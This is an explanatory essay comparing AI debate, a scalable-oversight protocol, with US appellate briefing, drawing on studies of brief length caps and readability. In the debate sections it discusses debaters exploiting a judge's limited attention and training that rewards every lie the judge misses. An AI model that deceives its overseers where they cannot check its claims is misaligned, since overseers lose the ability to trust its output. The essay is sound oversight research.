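# What legal research on brief length and judicial attention implies for AI debate

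## What is AI debate, and why compare its judge with an appeals judge?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human judge in mind. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues still call debate the leading protocol of its kind, but they doubt that human judges can follow it, and they propose a replacement.

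Appeals courts have run a similar contest for much longer. Two parties file written arguments, called briefs, with judges who did not see the events in dispute and have many other cases to decide. Courts limit the length of briefs, and legal scholars have studied which briefs win and what happens when judges run short of time. Debate researchers have far less experience with busy human readers, which is the main reason to look at the courts' record. How much of that record applies to AI debate depends on how similar the two procedures are.

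### How a debate works

The simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

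The two debaters can be copies of one model that practices against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. The debates are mainly for training. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate, because a debater trained to face challenges should open with an answer it can defend.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. They never discuss other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every argument and counterargument, which is far too big to show to a person.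 The debate follows a single path through that tree, chosen by two strong opponents. Irving and colleagues think debates can therefore be short, because long arguments are usually long only because they cover many branches.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues built a website to try this out. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The honest player might say that a small rectangle is centered on the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to argue for a dog, calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which the rules let a player reveal to the judge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game,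 though they ran no formal experiment.

They also expressed this hope mathematically. They replaced the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence x for H to check, the question becomes whether H(q, x) accepts for some x, which covers the problems in the class NP. If a second system can reply, the first needs an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y. If the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

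The judge has little to do in a debate about how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks a half where it is false. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about n rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, whereas counting directly would mean testing 2ⁿ numbers. Irving and colleagues offer these results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

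When the judge is a person, the scarce resource is that person's time. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed training another model to predict human verdicts, so that people would judge only a minority of debates. They also worried that debates could be too long for the judge to follow, and imagined one with 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. Such a judge can still decide correctly in theory, but they wrote that whether a real one would is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the related idea that debate helps only once judges reach some minimum level of ability, and calls for experiments with people to find out whether they reach it.

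In most experiments, unlike in the 2018 design, the researchers assign the answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), one debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The baseline, now the usual comparison, was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Some AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. Such discussions have no judge whose attention can run out, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes them from debate before a judge.

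### How a US appeal works

The party that loses in a federal trial court can normally take the case to a federal court of appeals, which has to decide it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) contrasts this duty with the Supreme Court's freedom to choose nearly all of its cases, and reports that the twelve regional courts of appeals decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in fiscal year 2025.

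The appellant, the party that wants the decision overturned, writes first. According to the federal judiciary's guide, U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the appellant's brief tries to persuade the judges that the trial court erred and that they should reverse its decision. The appellee, the party defending the decision, answers that the trial court was right, or that any error was too small to affect the outcome. The appellant may then file a reply, which is the last brief. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 31. Serving and Filing Briefs* gives the appellant 40 days to file after the record of the case reaches the court, then gives the appellee 30 days to answer and the appellant 21 days to reply.

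A panel of three judges decides the case. Sometimes the lawyers also appear in person, usually for about 15 minutes a side, and the judges question them. This oral argument has become the exception. According to U.S. Courts, 23.8% of decisions on the merits in the year to September 2025 followed oral argument, and the rest were made from the briefs alone.

Appellate judges also have help with the reading. Levy (2014), in *Judging Justice on Appeal*, reviews a book on overloaded appeals courts by the legal scholars William Richman and William Reynolds. They report that each appellate judge has four law clerks, lawyers who work in the judge's own office. The courts also employed about 500 staff attorneys in 2008, nearly three for every judgeship, who work for the court as a whole. *Case Management Procedures in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Hooper, Miletich and Levy, 2011) describes how staff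 attorneys screen appeals and prepare cases for decision without oral argument. Most of that work consists of memoranda. Richman and Reynolds found that a memorandum often comes with a draft opinion, which the court often adopts with minor changes. In many appeals, then, the judges may rely on a staff member's account of the arguments as much as on the briefs.

### What the two have in common

Both procedures put rival advocates in front of someone who knows less about the matter than they do and cannot spend long on it. Both also save the judge's attention by delegating some of the work. In Irving and colleagues' plan, a model that predicts verdicts does roughly what a staff attorney does for a panel of appeals judges, except that the judges on the panel still take some part in each decision.

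The gap in knowledge is somewhat different, though. An appeals judge is an expert in law who is new to the particular case, while the judge of a debate may face debaters that reason better than any person. Jiang and colleagues object to debate experiments that merely hide a text from the judge, because missing information is a poor substitute for missing ability. The same objection applies to lessons from appeals, since we can learn something from courts about readers who lack facts and time, but little about readers who could not follow the argument however much time they had.

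BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* instead compares the debate judge with a lay jury, whose members are experts in neither law nor forensics. A jury is the better model of a judge who doesn't know the subject, but jurors mostly listen, and they hear one case. An appeals judge reads written arguments of limited length in one dispute after another, which is closer to what people would do if they supervised AI systems by reading transcripts.

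Debate researchers have looked to the courts before. Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy and wrote that knowing when it reaches the truth, and when it fails to, would help in designing debates. Michael and colleagues listed critics' objections to adversarial trials. Critics say that the more skilled advocate can win by tricks, that American prosecutors have more money and better access to evidence than the defense, and that lawyers withhold evidence to ambush the other side. They also say that trials grow so long and costly that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests, and that witness testimony is distorted before it reaches the court.

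Some legal systems avoid these problems by having a neutral magistrate run the investigation. Michael and colleagues do not think AI developers can copy that, because a neutral AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and supplying that incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve. They think two of the complaints apply less to AI, because using the same model on both sides removes differences in skill, and long debates are far easier to run with machines than with people in a courtroom. They leave open whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

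*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, draws instead on the rules about what a jury may hear. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence when the risk of confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweighs its value as proof. The post suggests training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. One reader replied that rules made for trials may not generalize to debate. Another, commenting on a copy of the post, asked why anyone should think these rules had evolved towards truth rather than the other purposes of a legal system. That doubt is fair, and it also applies to limits on briefs, because a court may cap length to get through its cases, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

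### Where they differ

Nobody can look up the right outcome of an appeal. A higher court may overturn the decision, but that only adds another verdict. Studies of briefs can therefore count who won and cannot count how often the court was right. Michael and colleagues could count exactly that, since they used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and hid the stories from the judges. The distinction matters for everything that legal research might teach about length or clarity, because a feature that helps briefs win could help the wrong side as much as the right one. (A debate about a question that nobody has answered yet has no answer key either, which is why researchers test the method on questions that somebody has.)

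Lawyers argue for whoever hires them, whereas debaters in the 2018 design choose their own answers, and may even choose the same one, so the rules require nobody to lie. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made, whereas an appellant with one bad argument and one good one can still win on the good one. If judges applied this debate rule strictly, debaters would have a strong reason to leave out weak points, a pressure towards brevity that courts lack. It is unclear whether people would apply it strictly. Irving and colleagues themselves feared that a judge might still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown another of that debater's points to be misleading.

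A lawyer also owes the court candor, and risks a fine or even the loss of a license for deceiving it. A debater instead faces training, which can punish every lie the judge notices but, by the same mechanism, reward every lie the judge misses. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to penalize lies heavily, yet the judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious one.

An appellant starts well behind the other side, whereas debaters usually start level. U.S. Courts figures for the year to September 2025 show reversals in 7.9% of appeals decided on the merits, and in 11.5% of civil cases between private parties. These figures count partial reversals as affirmances, so the share of appellants who won something is somewhat higher. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. An appeals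 judge who stays undecided also leaves the lower court's decision in place by default. Debate has no such default, and Michael and colleagues let their judges report a probability instead of just picking an answer, so that they could express doubt after a confusing debate.

Writing also costs less in AI debate than in court. A longer brief means paying for more of a lawyer's hours, which gives a party some reason of its own to stop writing. AI text costs almost nothing to produce, and a debater will fill whatever space the rules allow if filling it helps to win. Michael and colleagues count cheaper argument among the advantages of AI over the courtroom. They are right about the cost, but a person still has to read the result at the same speed as before. Their own protocol reflects this by capping the characters in every turn and taking a small amount off the judge's score for each extra round.

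## How do courts cap briefs, and do shorter briefs win more often?

The federal courts of appeals have capped the length of briefs since the first Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure in 1967. Today each party's main, or principal, brief may be up to 13,000 words. Many judges think that lawyers write too much and that short briefs persuade better, but researchers who counted the words in real briefs found that appellants with longer briefs win more often. Anyone who sets a cap for lawyers or AI debaters needs to know whether the extra words help, and this correlation alone doesn't show that they do.

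### From 50 pages to 13,000 words

*"Too Many Notes"?* (Sisk and Heise, 2015) traces the early history of the cap. The 1967 rule allowed 50 printed pages or 70 typewritten ones, and in 1979 the rulemakers set the limit at 50 pages for both. By 1997 the Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules of procedure, had concluded that lawyers could use word processors to fit up to 40% more material into the same number of pages. So in 1998 the rulemakers switched to word limits, allowing 14,000 words for a principal brief and 7,000 for a reply.

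In 2014 the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, proposed cutting the limit from 14,000 words to 12,500. It presented the cut as a correction, because 14,000 words over 50 pages is 280 words a page, and the committee believed that a traditional brief held about 250. *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, by the committee's chairman (Colloton, 2015), cites a 1993 study for the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, that recommended a figure of 250. It also cites a court clerk's 2013 sample of 210 briefs filed in the Eighth Circuit between 1995 and 1998, which averaged 259 words a page.

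Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, who had drafted the 1998 rule, replied that the number was no mistake. He had taken it from his own court's rule, which was based on a word count of professionally printed Supreme Court briefs. A similar count of briefs that law firms produced themselves gave about 13,000 words for 50 pages. He said the drafters chose the higher figure to be generous and to spare the courts many requests for extra space, and that they cared more about stopping tricks with small type and footnotes than about making briefs shorter. The Council of Appellate Lawyers' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015) defended the old limit on similar grounds. A typewriter gives every letter the same width and fits about 250 words on a page, while a word processor with proportional type fits at least 280.

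Both sides had a point, since the right number of words per page depends on how the page was produced. Colloton's summary of the committee's records also shows some bargaining. In 1994 the committee published a limit of 12,500 words, lawyers objected that this was less than 50 pages, and the committee raised it to 14,000. Some members suggested 13,000 in 1997 as a better match, but the majority kept 14,000, and several members wanted to avoid reopening the controversy. Nobody in this exchange based a limit on how much a judge can read and absorb. Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who chaired the Standing Committee, said the 50-page limit had itself been arbitrary, according to meeting minutes (Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, 2015).

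The committee settled on 260 words a page, which gives limits of 13,000 words for a principal brief and 6,500 for a reply, effective December 1, 2016. Headings, footnotes and quotations count towards the total, but the cover page, the tables of contents and citations, and the lawyers' certificates do not, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Changes to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2016). Every appeals court must accept a brief within the limit and may allow longer ones. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed another 1,000 words, according to Advocate's *Bringing a Ninth Circuit appeal*.

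The 13,000-word limit is still in force. It appears in the copy of Rule 32 that the Second Circuit posts for lawyers, and the changes to that rule in the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) concern amicus briefs, which people outside the dispute file to advise the court. In an ordinary appeal with two principal briefs and a reply, the parties can file up to 32,500 words in total. The maximum was 35,000 before 2016, so the reform, which followed two years of argument, cut it by about 7%.

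### Why judges want less and lawyers want more

Sisk and Heise collect judges' blunt advice on brief length. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, wrote that judges who see a lot of words immediately think "LOSER, LOSER." Patricia Wald, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, advised that "the shorter and punchier the brief the better." Judge Ruggero Aldisert put "Too long. Too long. Too long." at the top of a list of common complaints about briefs.

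These judges give different reasons for the advice. Kozinski thinks length is a sign of a weak case, because a lawyer with a good argument would simply make it. Silberman (2015), a D.C. Circuit judge who wrote to support the cut, was more worried about attention, and argued that long factual background and marginal arguments can lead a judge to give too little weight to the core of the case. If he is right, a true and relevant sentence can hurt the side that wrote it. He added that many lawyers write up to the limit whether or not the case needs it, and that judges, as the "consumers" of briefs, should have more say over their length than the lawyers who produce them.

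All the judges of the D.C. Circuit supported the proposal, as did every active Tenth Circuit judge who took part. The Justice Department also supported it but asked the committee to recognize that some cases need more space. Most practicing lawyers who commented opposed it. Colloton counts 22 law firms or public interest groups, 10 professional associations, and one judge among the opponents. Easterbrook also opposed the cut. Horvitz & Levy's *Briefs Are All About the Words, Not Pages* quotes his view that most briefs in his court were already shorter than 14,000 words, and that lawyers who thought they needed the full length should be able to use it without asking permission.

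The lawyers' main objection was that a lower word limit would do the most harm in complex appeals. Such an appeal may follow a long trial, involve several parties or raise a legal question that no court has answered. A lawyer who leaves an issue out, or covers it too thinly, usually loses the right to have the court consider it. Oral argument is now the exception, so the lawyer may get no chance to fill a gap. Lawyers can ask for more words, but several courts discourage this. The Fifth Circuit required them to submit a draft of the overlong brief at least ten days before the deadline, and one lawyer on the committee couldn't imagine a client agreeing to show the other side a draft that early.

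The Council of Appellate Lawyers also doubted that a cap would improve bad writing, and quoted a lawyer who predicted "slightly shorter bad briefs." It instead proposed remedies such as better training, more readable typography and an end to the required summary of argument, which makes some repetition inevitable.

The judges on the committee answered that rules should fit the ordinary case. One of them imagined the Eleventh Circuit deciding about 6,200 cases a year, perhaps 200 of them complex. The typical case, he said, has one or two issues and doesn't need 14,000 words. Another judge conceded that a higher limit lets in some valid points that lawyers would otherwise omit, but thought it also makes them less careful about sorting good issues from bad. A lower limit, he argued, rewards lawyers for making each point crisply and only once.

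Wald asked for short briefs but insisted that "everything that counts has to be in" them, and admitted that this might seem inconsistent. Appellate lawyer Martin Siegel, whom Sisk and Heise quote, says it is hard to satisfy both demands because judges want the quickest route to a correct decision, while lawyers are paid to win and don't know in advance which route the judges will take.

### What the word counts show

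Sisk and Heise tested the judges' advice using civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 2010 to 2013. They left out criminal, prisoner, immigration and bankruptcy cases, and any appeal in which one side had no lawyer. They drew 50 unpublished decisions at random from each year, then added published decisions until the mix matched the court's output. For each appeal they recorded the length of both sides' opening briefs and how each judge voted. They counted a vote to overturn any part of the ruling as a vote to reverse.

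Of the 816 votes in the sample, 34.4% were to reverse. That is about three times the official reversal rate for private civil appeals, which excludes partial reversals. The average lengths were as follows.

| | Votes to reverse (appellant wins) | Votes to affirm (appellee wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Appellant's opening brief | 10,355 words | 8,776 words |
| Appellee's brief | 10,491 words | 9,752 words |

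In the raw figures, winning appellants wrote about 1,600 words more than losing ones, and every appellant with a brief of 3,000 words or fewer lost. The reversal rate reached nearly 55% for briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words but was about 45% for the longest briefs, those of 12,001 to 14,000 words.

Sisk and Heise next used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor when the others stay the same. They controlled for the type of issue, the stage at which the trial court had decided the case, the kinds of parties, the lawyers' experience, whether the court heard oral argument and whether it published its decision. Judges still voted to reverse more often when the appellant's brief was longer, a result significant at the 1% level. The length of the appellee's brief made no detectable difference (p = 0.65). In published decisions alone, however, appellees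 with longer briefs kept their trial-court victories more often.

With three judges to a panel, the 816 votes come from roughly 270 appeals. Judges on a panel read the same briefs and usually agree, so the effective sample is smaller than 816. Sisk and Heise adjusted their main model for the same judges sitting in many cases, but this doesn't fully account for several judges voting on one appeal. The result for very short briefs rests on only 39 observations. If these are votes, as elsewhere in the study, they come from about 13 appeals.

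Heise and Sisk then joined Adam Samaha, another law professor, to extend the work to the Second and Eighth Circuits. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (2020) again found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive. The three called the evidence in favor of long appellants' briefs "provocative," and thought any real association probably lay towards the upper end of the range. They warned that results varied between the three courts, and that some depended on how they grouped related votes in the statistics.

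According to SoCal Appellate's *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018), a separate study of every Eighth Circuit case that ended in an opinion in 2016 found no statistically significant link between an appellant's success and the length of the brief, the number of issues or the number of words spent stating each issue. The post also reports that appellants did better if they took part in oral argument. They did better the more sources they cited, up to somewhere between 43 and 50 depending on the measure of success, and worse beyond that. The post, on a blog for California appellate lawyers, summarizes Steven Morrison's article about the study. The full paper is Morrison and Darby (2019), *Testing — and Mostly Rejecting — the Folk Wisdom of the Effective Appellate Brief*.

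Morrison concluded that lawyers should feel free to argue as many or as few issues as they like, but the result doesn't support going that far. One year of one court's cases may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and earlier work on the Ninth Circuit did find a link between the number of issues and the outcome. Samaha and colleagues report that in this earlier work, which includes Samaha's *Looking over a Crowd* (2017), judges were more likely to affirm when the appellant raised more issues, but more likely to reverse when the brief was longer.

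This combination fits the judges' advice better than the figures on length do. Perhaps appellants gain by developing a few arguments fully and lose by adding weak ones. But lawyers may also raise more issues when they have no strong argument, so a long list could result from a bad case and have no effect of its own.

### Why longer briefs could win more often without helping

Judges who recommend brevity are comparing two versions of the same brief, but the studies compare briefs from different cases. Complex appeals tend to need longer briefs. If judges also reverse complex cases more often, long briefs will do well on average even if every one of them would have been better shorter.

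Suppose, for example, that a court decides 100 simple appeals and 100 complex ones. In the simple appeals, 70 appellants file short briefs and 30 file long ones. In the complex appeals, 30 file short briefs and 70 file long ones.

| | Short briefs | Reversal rate | Long briefs | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple appeals | 70 | 20% | 30 | 15% |
| Complex appeals | 30 | 50% | 70 | 45% |
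| All appeals | 100 | 29% | 100 | 36% |

Appellants who file long briefs win five percentage points less often in both simple and complex appeals, but seven points more often over all 200 appeals. The overall win rate is (70 × 20% + 30 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 29% for short briefs and (30 × 15% + 70 × 45%) ÷ 100 = 36% for long ones. Long briefs do better overall because most of them come from complex appeals, where appellants win more often whatever they file. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they call complexity a confounder because it affects both the length of the brief and the outcome.

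Sisk and Heise favor an explanation of this kind. They think the civil appeals most likely to succeed may also be the complicated ones, which take longer to explain. Their averages support this, since appellees' briefs were also longer in the cases that appellants won. If length helped whoever wrote more, appellees who won should have filed longer briefs than appellees who lost. Instead, both sides seem to have had more to write about in the cases that appellants won, though an appellee may also write more just because it has a longer brief to answer.

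A regression can remove this kind of distortion only if researchers can measure complexity. Sisk and Heise used oral argument and publication as rough signs of it, but judges usually decide on both after the briefs are in. A persuasive brief might lead a panel to hear argument, and controlling for argument would then hide part of the brief's effect. An appeal's complexity before anyone writes a brief is much harder to observe.

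Samaha and colleagues added measures of how complicated the case had been in the trial court, and the results don't fit the explanation neatly. Complex trial proceedings were, if anything, associated with votes to affirm. If such cases also produce longer briefs, ignoring complexity would make long briefs look worse than they are, the opposite of the invented example. Cross-appeals, in which both sides attack the trial court's decision, were associated with votes to reverse. So "complexity" may cover several factors with different effects on the outcome.

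The strength of the case is another possible confounder, and probably a more troublesome one. A client with good grounds for appeal has reason to pay for a thorough brief, while a lawyer with a hopeless appeal may have little to write. Samaha and colleagues acknowledge that long briefs may simply reflect weaknesses in the trial court's decision that their data don't capture. Nobody has an objective measure of how strong an appeal was before the judges ruled on it.

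### What this means for a cap

These studies give no evidence that a cap helps appellants by keeping them from writing too much. They also can't show whether a cap does harm. Judges may still want one to save reading time, which was a large part of their argument in 2015.

Sisk and Heise argued that a cut to the length limit could hurt appellants most, because they have to explain the case from the beginning and persuade judges to overturn a ruling they would normally leave alone. Many of those appellants are probably plaintiffs, since nearly three-quarters of the judges' votes came in cases that the trial court had ended before trial. But Sisk and Heise also called it "absurd" to suppose that length itself directly causes success, and Colloton quoted that word when explaining why their correlation did not show causation.

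He was right about the correlation. Padding a complete brief with 1,000 empty words surely doesn't help, but cutting 1,000 useful words could still do harm. Sisk and Heise's warning depends on such cuts being harmful, which they cannot test with their data because they never observed the same appeal with both a longer and a shorter brief.

A cap also affects only the briefs that would otherwise exceed it. Colloton reports that about 23% of briefs in argued Eighth Circuit cases, and 27% of all briefs in the D.C. Circuit, exceeded 12,500 words. The average appellant in Sisk and Heise's sample wrote 9,320 words and would not have had to cut anything. Much of their correlation comes from the difference between very short briefs and fairly long ones, so it is weak evidence about the difference between 13,000 words and 14,000.

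The 2016 change offers a better comparison. Researchers could check whether reversal rates changed in courts that adopted the lower limit but not in the Ninth Circuit, which allowed 1,000 more words, looking only at the types of appeal in which lawyers used to write close to 14,000 words. The effect of such a small cut might be hard to detect, and even a clear change in reversal rates wouldn't show whether the side that was right won more often.

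A win rate also can't show which arguments lawyers left out. One lawyer on the committee gave the example of *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the 2006 Supreme Court case about trials before military commissions, in which he had taken part. His team argued, among other things, that the rules allowed the commission to exclude Hamdan from the courtroom. They didn't expect this point to decide the case, and he told the committee that they would have dropped it under a shorter limit, but it turned out to be the argument that mattered. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it illustrates a harm that judges are badly placed to notice. They see the repetition in the briefs they receive but not the arguments that lawyers cut to meet the limit, so they could be satisfied with shorter briefs while missing points that would have changed their minds.

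## Do clearer briefs win more often?

A judge can also miss a point that the lawyer included, because the writing is unclear. *Counting on Quality* (Feldman, 2016) quotes Justice Samuel Alito, who had sometimes reread a brief and still couldn't tell what it meant. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that bad writing can lose a strong case, since the judges may never notice that it is strong.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. More readable briefs won more often in federal trial courts, but researchers found no such link in a sample of appeals, and studies of the Supreme Court have conflicting results. Any effect is probably small, and it may come from better lawyers or stronger cases rather than the writing.

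### What a readability score measures

Much of this research uses readability scores, which estimate how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A score of 100 suits a reader with a fourth-grade education, 70 suits adults in general, and 30 is very difficult. A brief with 25 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word gets

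206.835 − (1.015 × 25) − (84.6 × 1.75) = 206.835 − 25.375 − 148.05 ≈ 33.4

That is a typical score for a brief. *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning* (Long and Christensen, 2011) found average scores of about 33 in the US Supreme Court and 35 to 36 in federal appeals courts and state supreme courts.

Word length strongly affects the score. If the lawyer replaces enough long words with short ones to lower the average from 1.75 syllables to 1.65, the score rises by about 8.5 points. To get the same gain from sentence length, the lawyer would have to cut about eight words from the average sentence.

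The formula doesn't measure meaning. "The buyer sued because the seller lied" and "The seller lied because the buyer sued" get the same score. A lawyer could also shuffle the paragraphs of a brief, or move the best argument to the end, without changing its score.

Readability formulas predict how people do on comprehension tests, and Long and Christensen report that adding more factors improves the prediction very little. But writers who aim for a better score can make their text harder to follow. Long sentences often express difficult ideas, and splitting them may remove the "because" or "unless" that connected the reasoning.

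Judges also don't read a brief straight through at an even pace. *Writing for Expert Readers* (Anderson, 2024) reviews studies of how lawyers read court decisions. Experienced readers looked for the context first, skimmed the headings, often jumped to the outcome, and slowed down at the parts that mattered for their purpose. The studies were small (one observed ten law students, eight lawyers and two judges), but they suggest that order and headings, which readability scores don't measure, matter a good deal to such readers.

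### Appeals: no detectable link

Long and Christensen scored the readability of 882 briefs from 266 US Supreme Court cases, 100 federal appeals and 90 state supreme court cases. They then estimated how the odds of reversal changed with each side's score, allowing for factors such as whether a judge dissented. Neither side's score made a significant difference. They concluded that more readable writing "will probably not win your appeal."

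Long and Christensen suggest three reasons why a brief's readability may not affect whether it wins. Lawyers' briefs may be too similar in readability for it to matter, the merits of an appeal may outweigh small differences in style, and judges may be educated enough to cope with any of these briefs. The average readability scores for different courts and types of writer are indeed close, but Long and Christensen also note a great deal of variation within each group, which weakens the first explanation.

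Measurement error could also have made a real link between readability and winning harder to detect. Long and Christensen left legal citations in the text, whose periods and abbreviations can distort a count of words per sentence. In *Words Count*, Spencer and Feldman (2018) scored a small sample of briefs with and without citations. The two sets of scores differed greatly and ranked the briefs in a different order.

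John Campbell's *Writing That Wins* (2017), as Spencer and Feldman summarize it, also found little. Campbell used editing software to compute eight measures for appellants' briefs in the US Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit and the California Supreme Court. None was significantly related to winning across all the briefs. In the Ninth Circuit alone, a low rate of passive verbs and a high overall style score were significantly related to winning. This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time if style had no effect, and Campbell looked at more than one court.

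### Trial courts: the more readable side wins more often

Spencer and Feldman studied motions for summary judgment, which ask a trial judge to decide a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. They collected 327 motions from federal and state courts, each with a brief from the moving party (the side that filed the motion) and one from its opponent. The moving party won 65% of the time.

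The researchers removed quotations and citations from every brief, computed 50 readability measures for each, and combined them into one score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then subtracted the opponent's score from the moving party's. A moving party with the more readable brief was significantly more likely to win, even after controlling for the lawyers' experience, the size of their firms and their earlier appearances before the same judge.

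According to Spencer and Feldman, the moving party's chance of winning rises from 42% to 85% as its brief goes from much less readable than the opponent's to much more readable. These are predictions from their statistical model for gaps of four standard deviations in either direction, which must be very rare. Their model implies much smaller changes for ordinary gaps:

| Moving party's score minus opponent's | Predicted chance that the moving party wins |
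|---|---|
| −4 | 42% |
| −1 | 61% |
| 0 | 67% |
| +1 | 72% |
| +4 | 85% |

Spencer and Feldman give the first and last figures, and the three in the middle follow from the same model. An advantage of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to a difference of about five or six percentage points. Given the margin of error, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than one point to about ten.

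They found the link in federal courts but not in state courts, where the estimate was positive but close to zero. They suggest that state judges have less time for these motions and are more reluctant to grant them. State judges in the sample also decided faster, taking 88 days on average compared with 143 in federal court. These figures suggest that clear writing matters less to judges in a hurry, which is the opposite of what one might expect. But the gap between the federal and state estimates is small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence.

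### The Supreme Court: the answer depends on the measure

In a 2016 study, Feldman analyzed 9,498 briefs that parties filed in the Supreme Court between 1946 and 2013. He scored their writing quality with an index of passive verbs, wordiness, lively language, sentence length and how positive the tone was. The chance of winning rose by about 20% from the bottom of the index to the top, after he controlled for the lawyers' experience and for how well each side's position matched the politics of the justice who wrote the opinion. This again compares extremes, and with so many briefs even a slight advantage can be statistically significant.

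He also used plagiarism software to measure how much of the Court's opinion overlapped with each brief. Overlap averaged 10.3% for the 100 best-written briefs and 5.7% for the 100 worst. But the quality index alone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in overlap, and the Flesch score for less than 1%.

Seven years later, Feldman returned to the question with Pamela Corley in *Does Quality Matter?* (Corley and Feldman 2023). They examined 489 cases for which they had Justice Harry Blackmun's private grades for each lawyer's oral argument, and scored the briefs with BriefCatch, an editing program for lawyers. Once they accounted for those grades and for whether each side had an elite lawyer, the better-written brief was no more likely to win a justice's vote. They got much the same result with Grammarly, a general writing program.

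The number of Supreme Court precedents in the brief did matter. In an average case, a justice had a 62% chance of voting for the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn the lower court's decision. That rose to 69% when the petitioner's lead in precedents was one standard deviation above average. Corley and Feldman conclude that the justices respond more to substance than to style. But their measure of substance is crude, because it counts a useless citation the same as a decisive one, and a side with the law in its favor has more precedents to cite.

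As in Sisk and Heise's study, controlling for oral argument may hide part of the brief's effect, because a clear brief could have raised the grade Justice Blackmun gave the oral argument.

Hazelton and Hinkle found a similar result in the largest collection of briefs, more than 26,000 Supreme Court briefs from 1984 to 2015, including those from outside groups. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing* reports that readability had no significant effect on who won, but the Court's opinions were more similar to the briefs of the more readable side. Perhaps clear writing mostly affects how judges explain a decision they would have made anyway. That still matters in court, because later judges follow the explanation as well as the result.

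### Why the studies disagree

Spencer and Feldman stress that they compared each brief with the opposing brief, while earlier researchers scored briefs in isolation. This doesn't explain the difference in results, because Spencer and Feldman also found a significant link using each brief's own score, and Long and Christensen included both sides' scores in their analysis. Comparing the briefs still seems sensible, since a judge has to choose between two sides and a dense brief may do no harm if the other one is just as dense.

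The type of court is a more plausible explanation. A summary judgment motion often depends on detailed facts that nobody has sorted out yet, and a clear account can save the judge a long search through the record. By the time a case reaches an appeals court, a trial judge has settled the facts and both sides have already argued the legal questions. Supreme Court justices also hear few cases, and each has several clerks to help read the briefs, so they are more likely to understand an unclear one. An AI debate over a long document that the judge has never seen is more like a summary judgment motion than a Supreme Court case, so if this explanation is right, clarity could matter more in such a debate.

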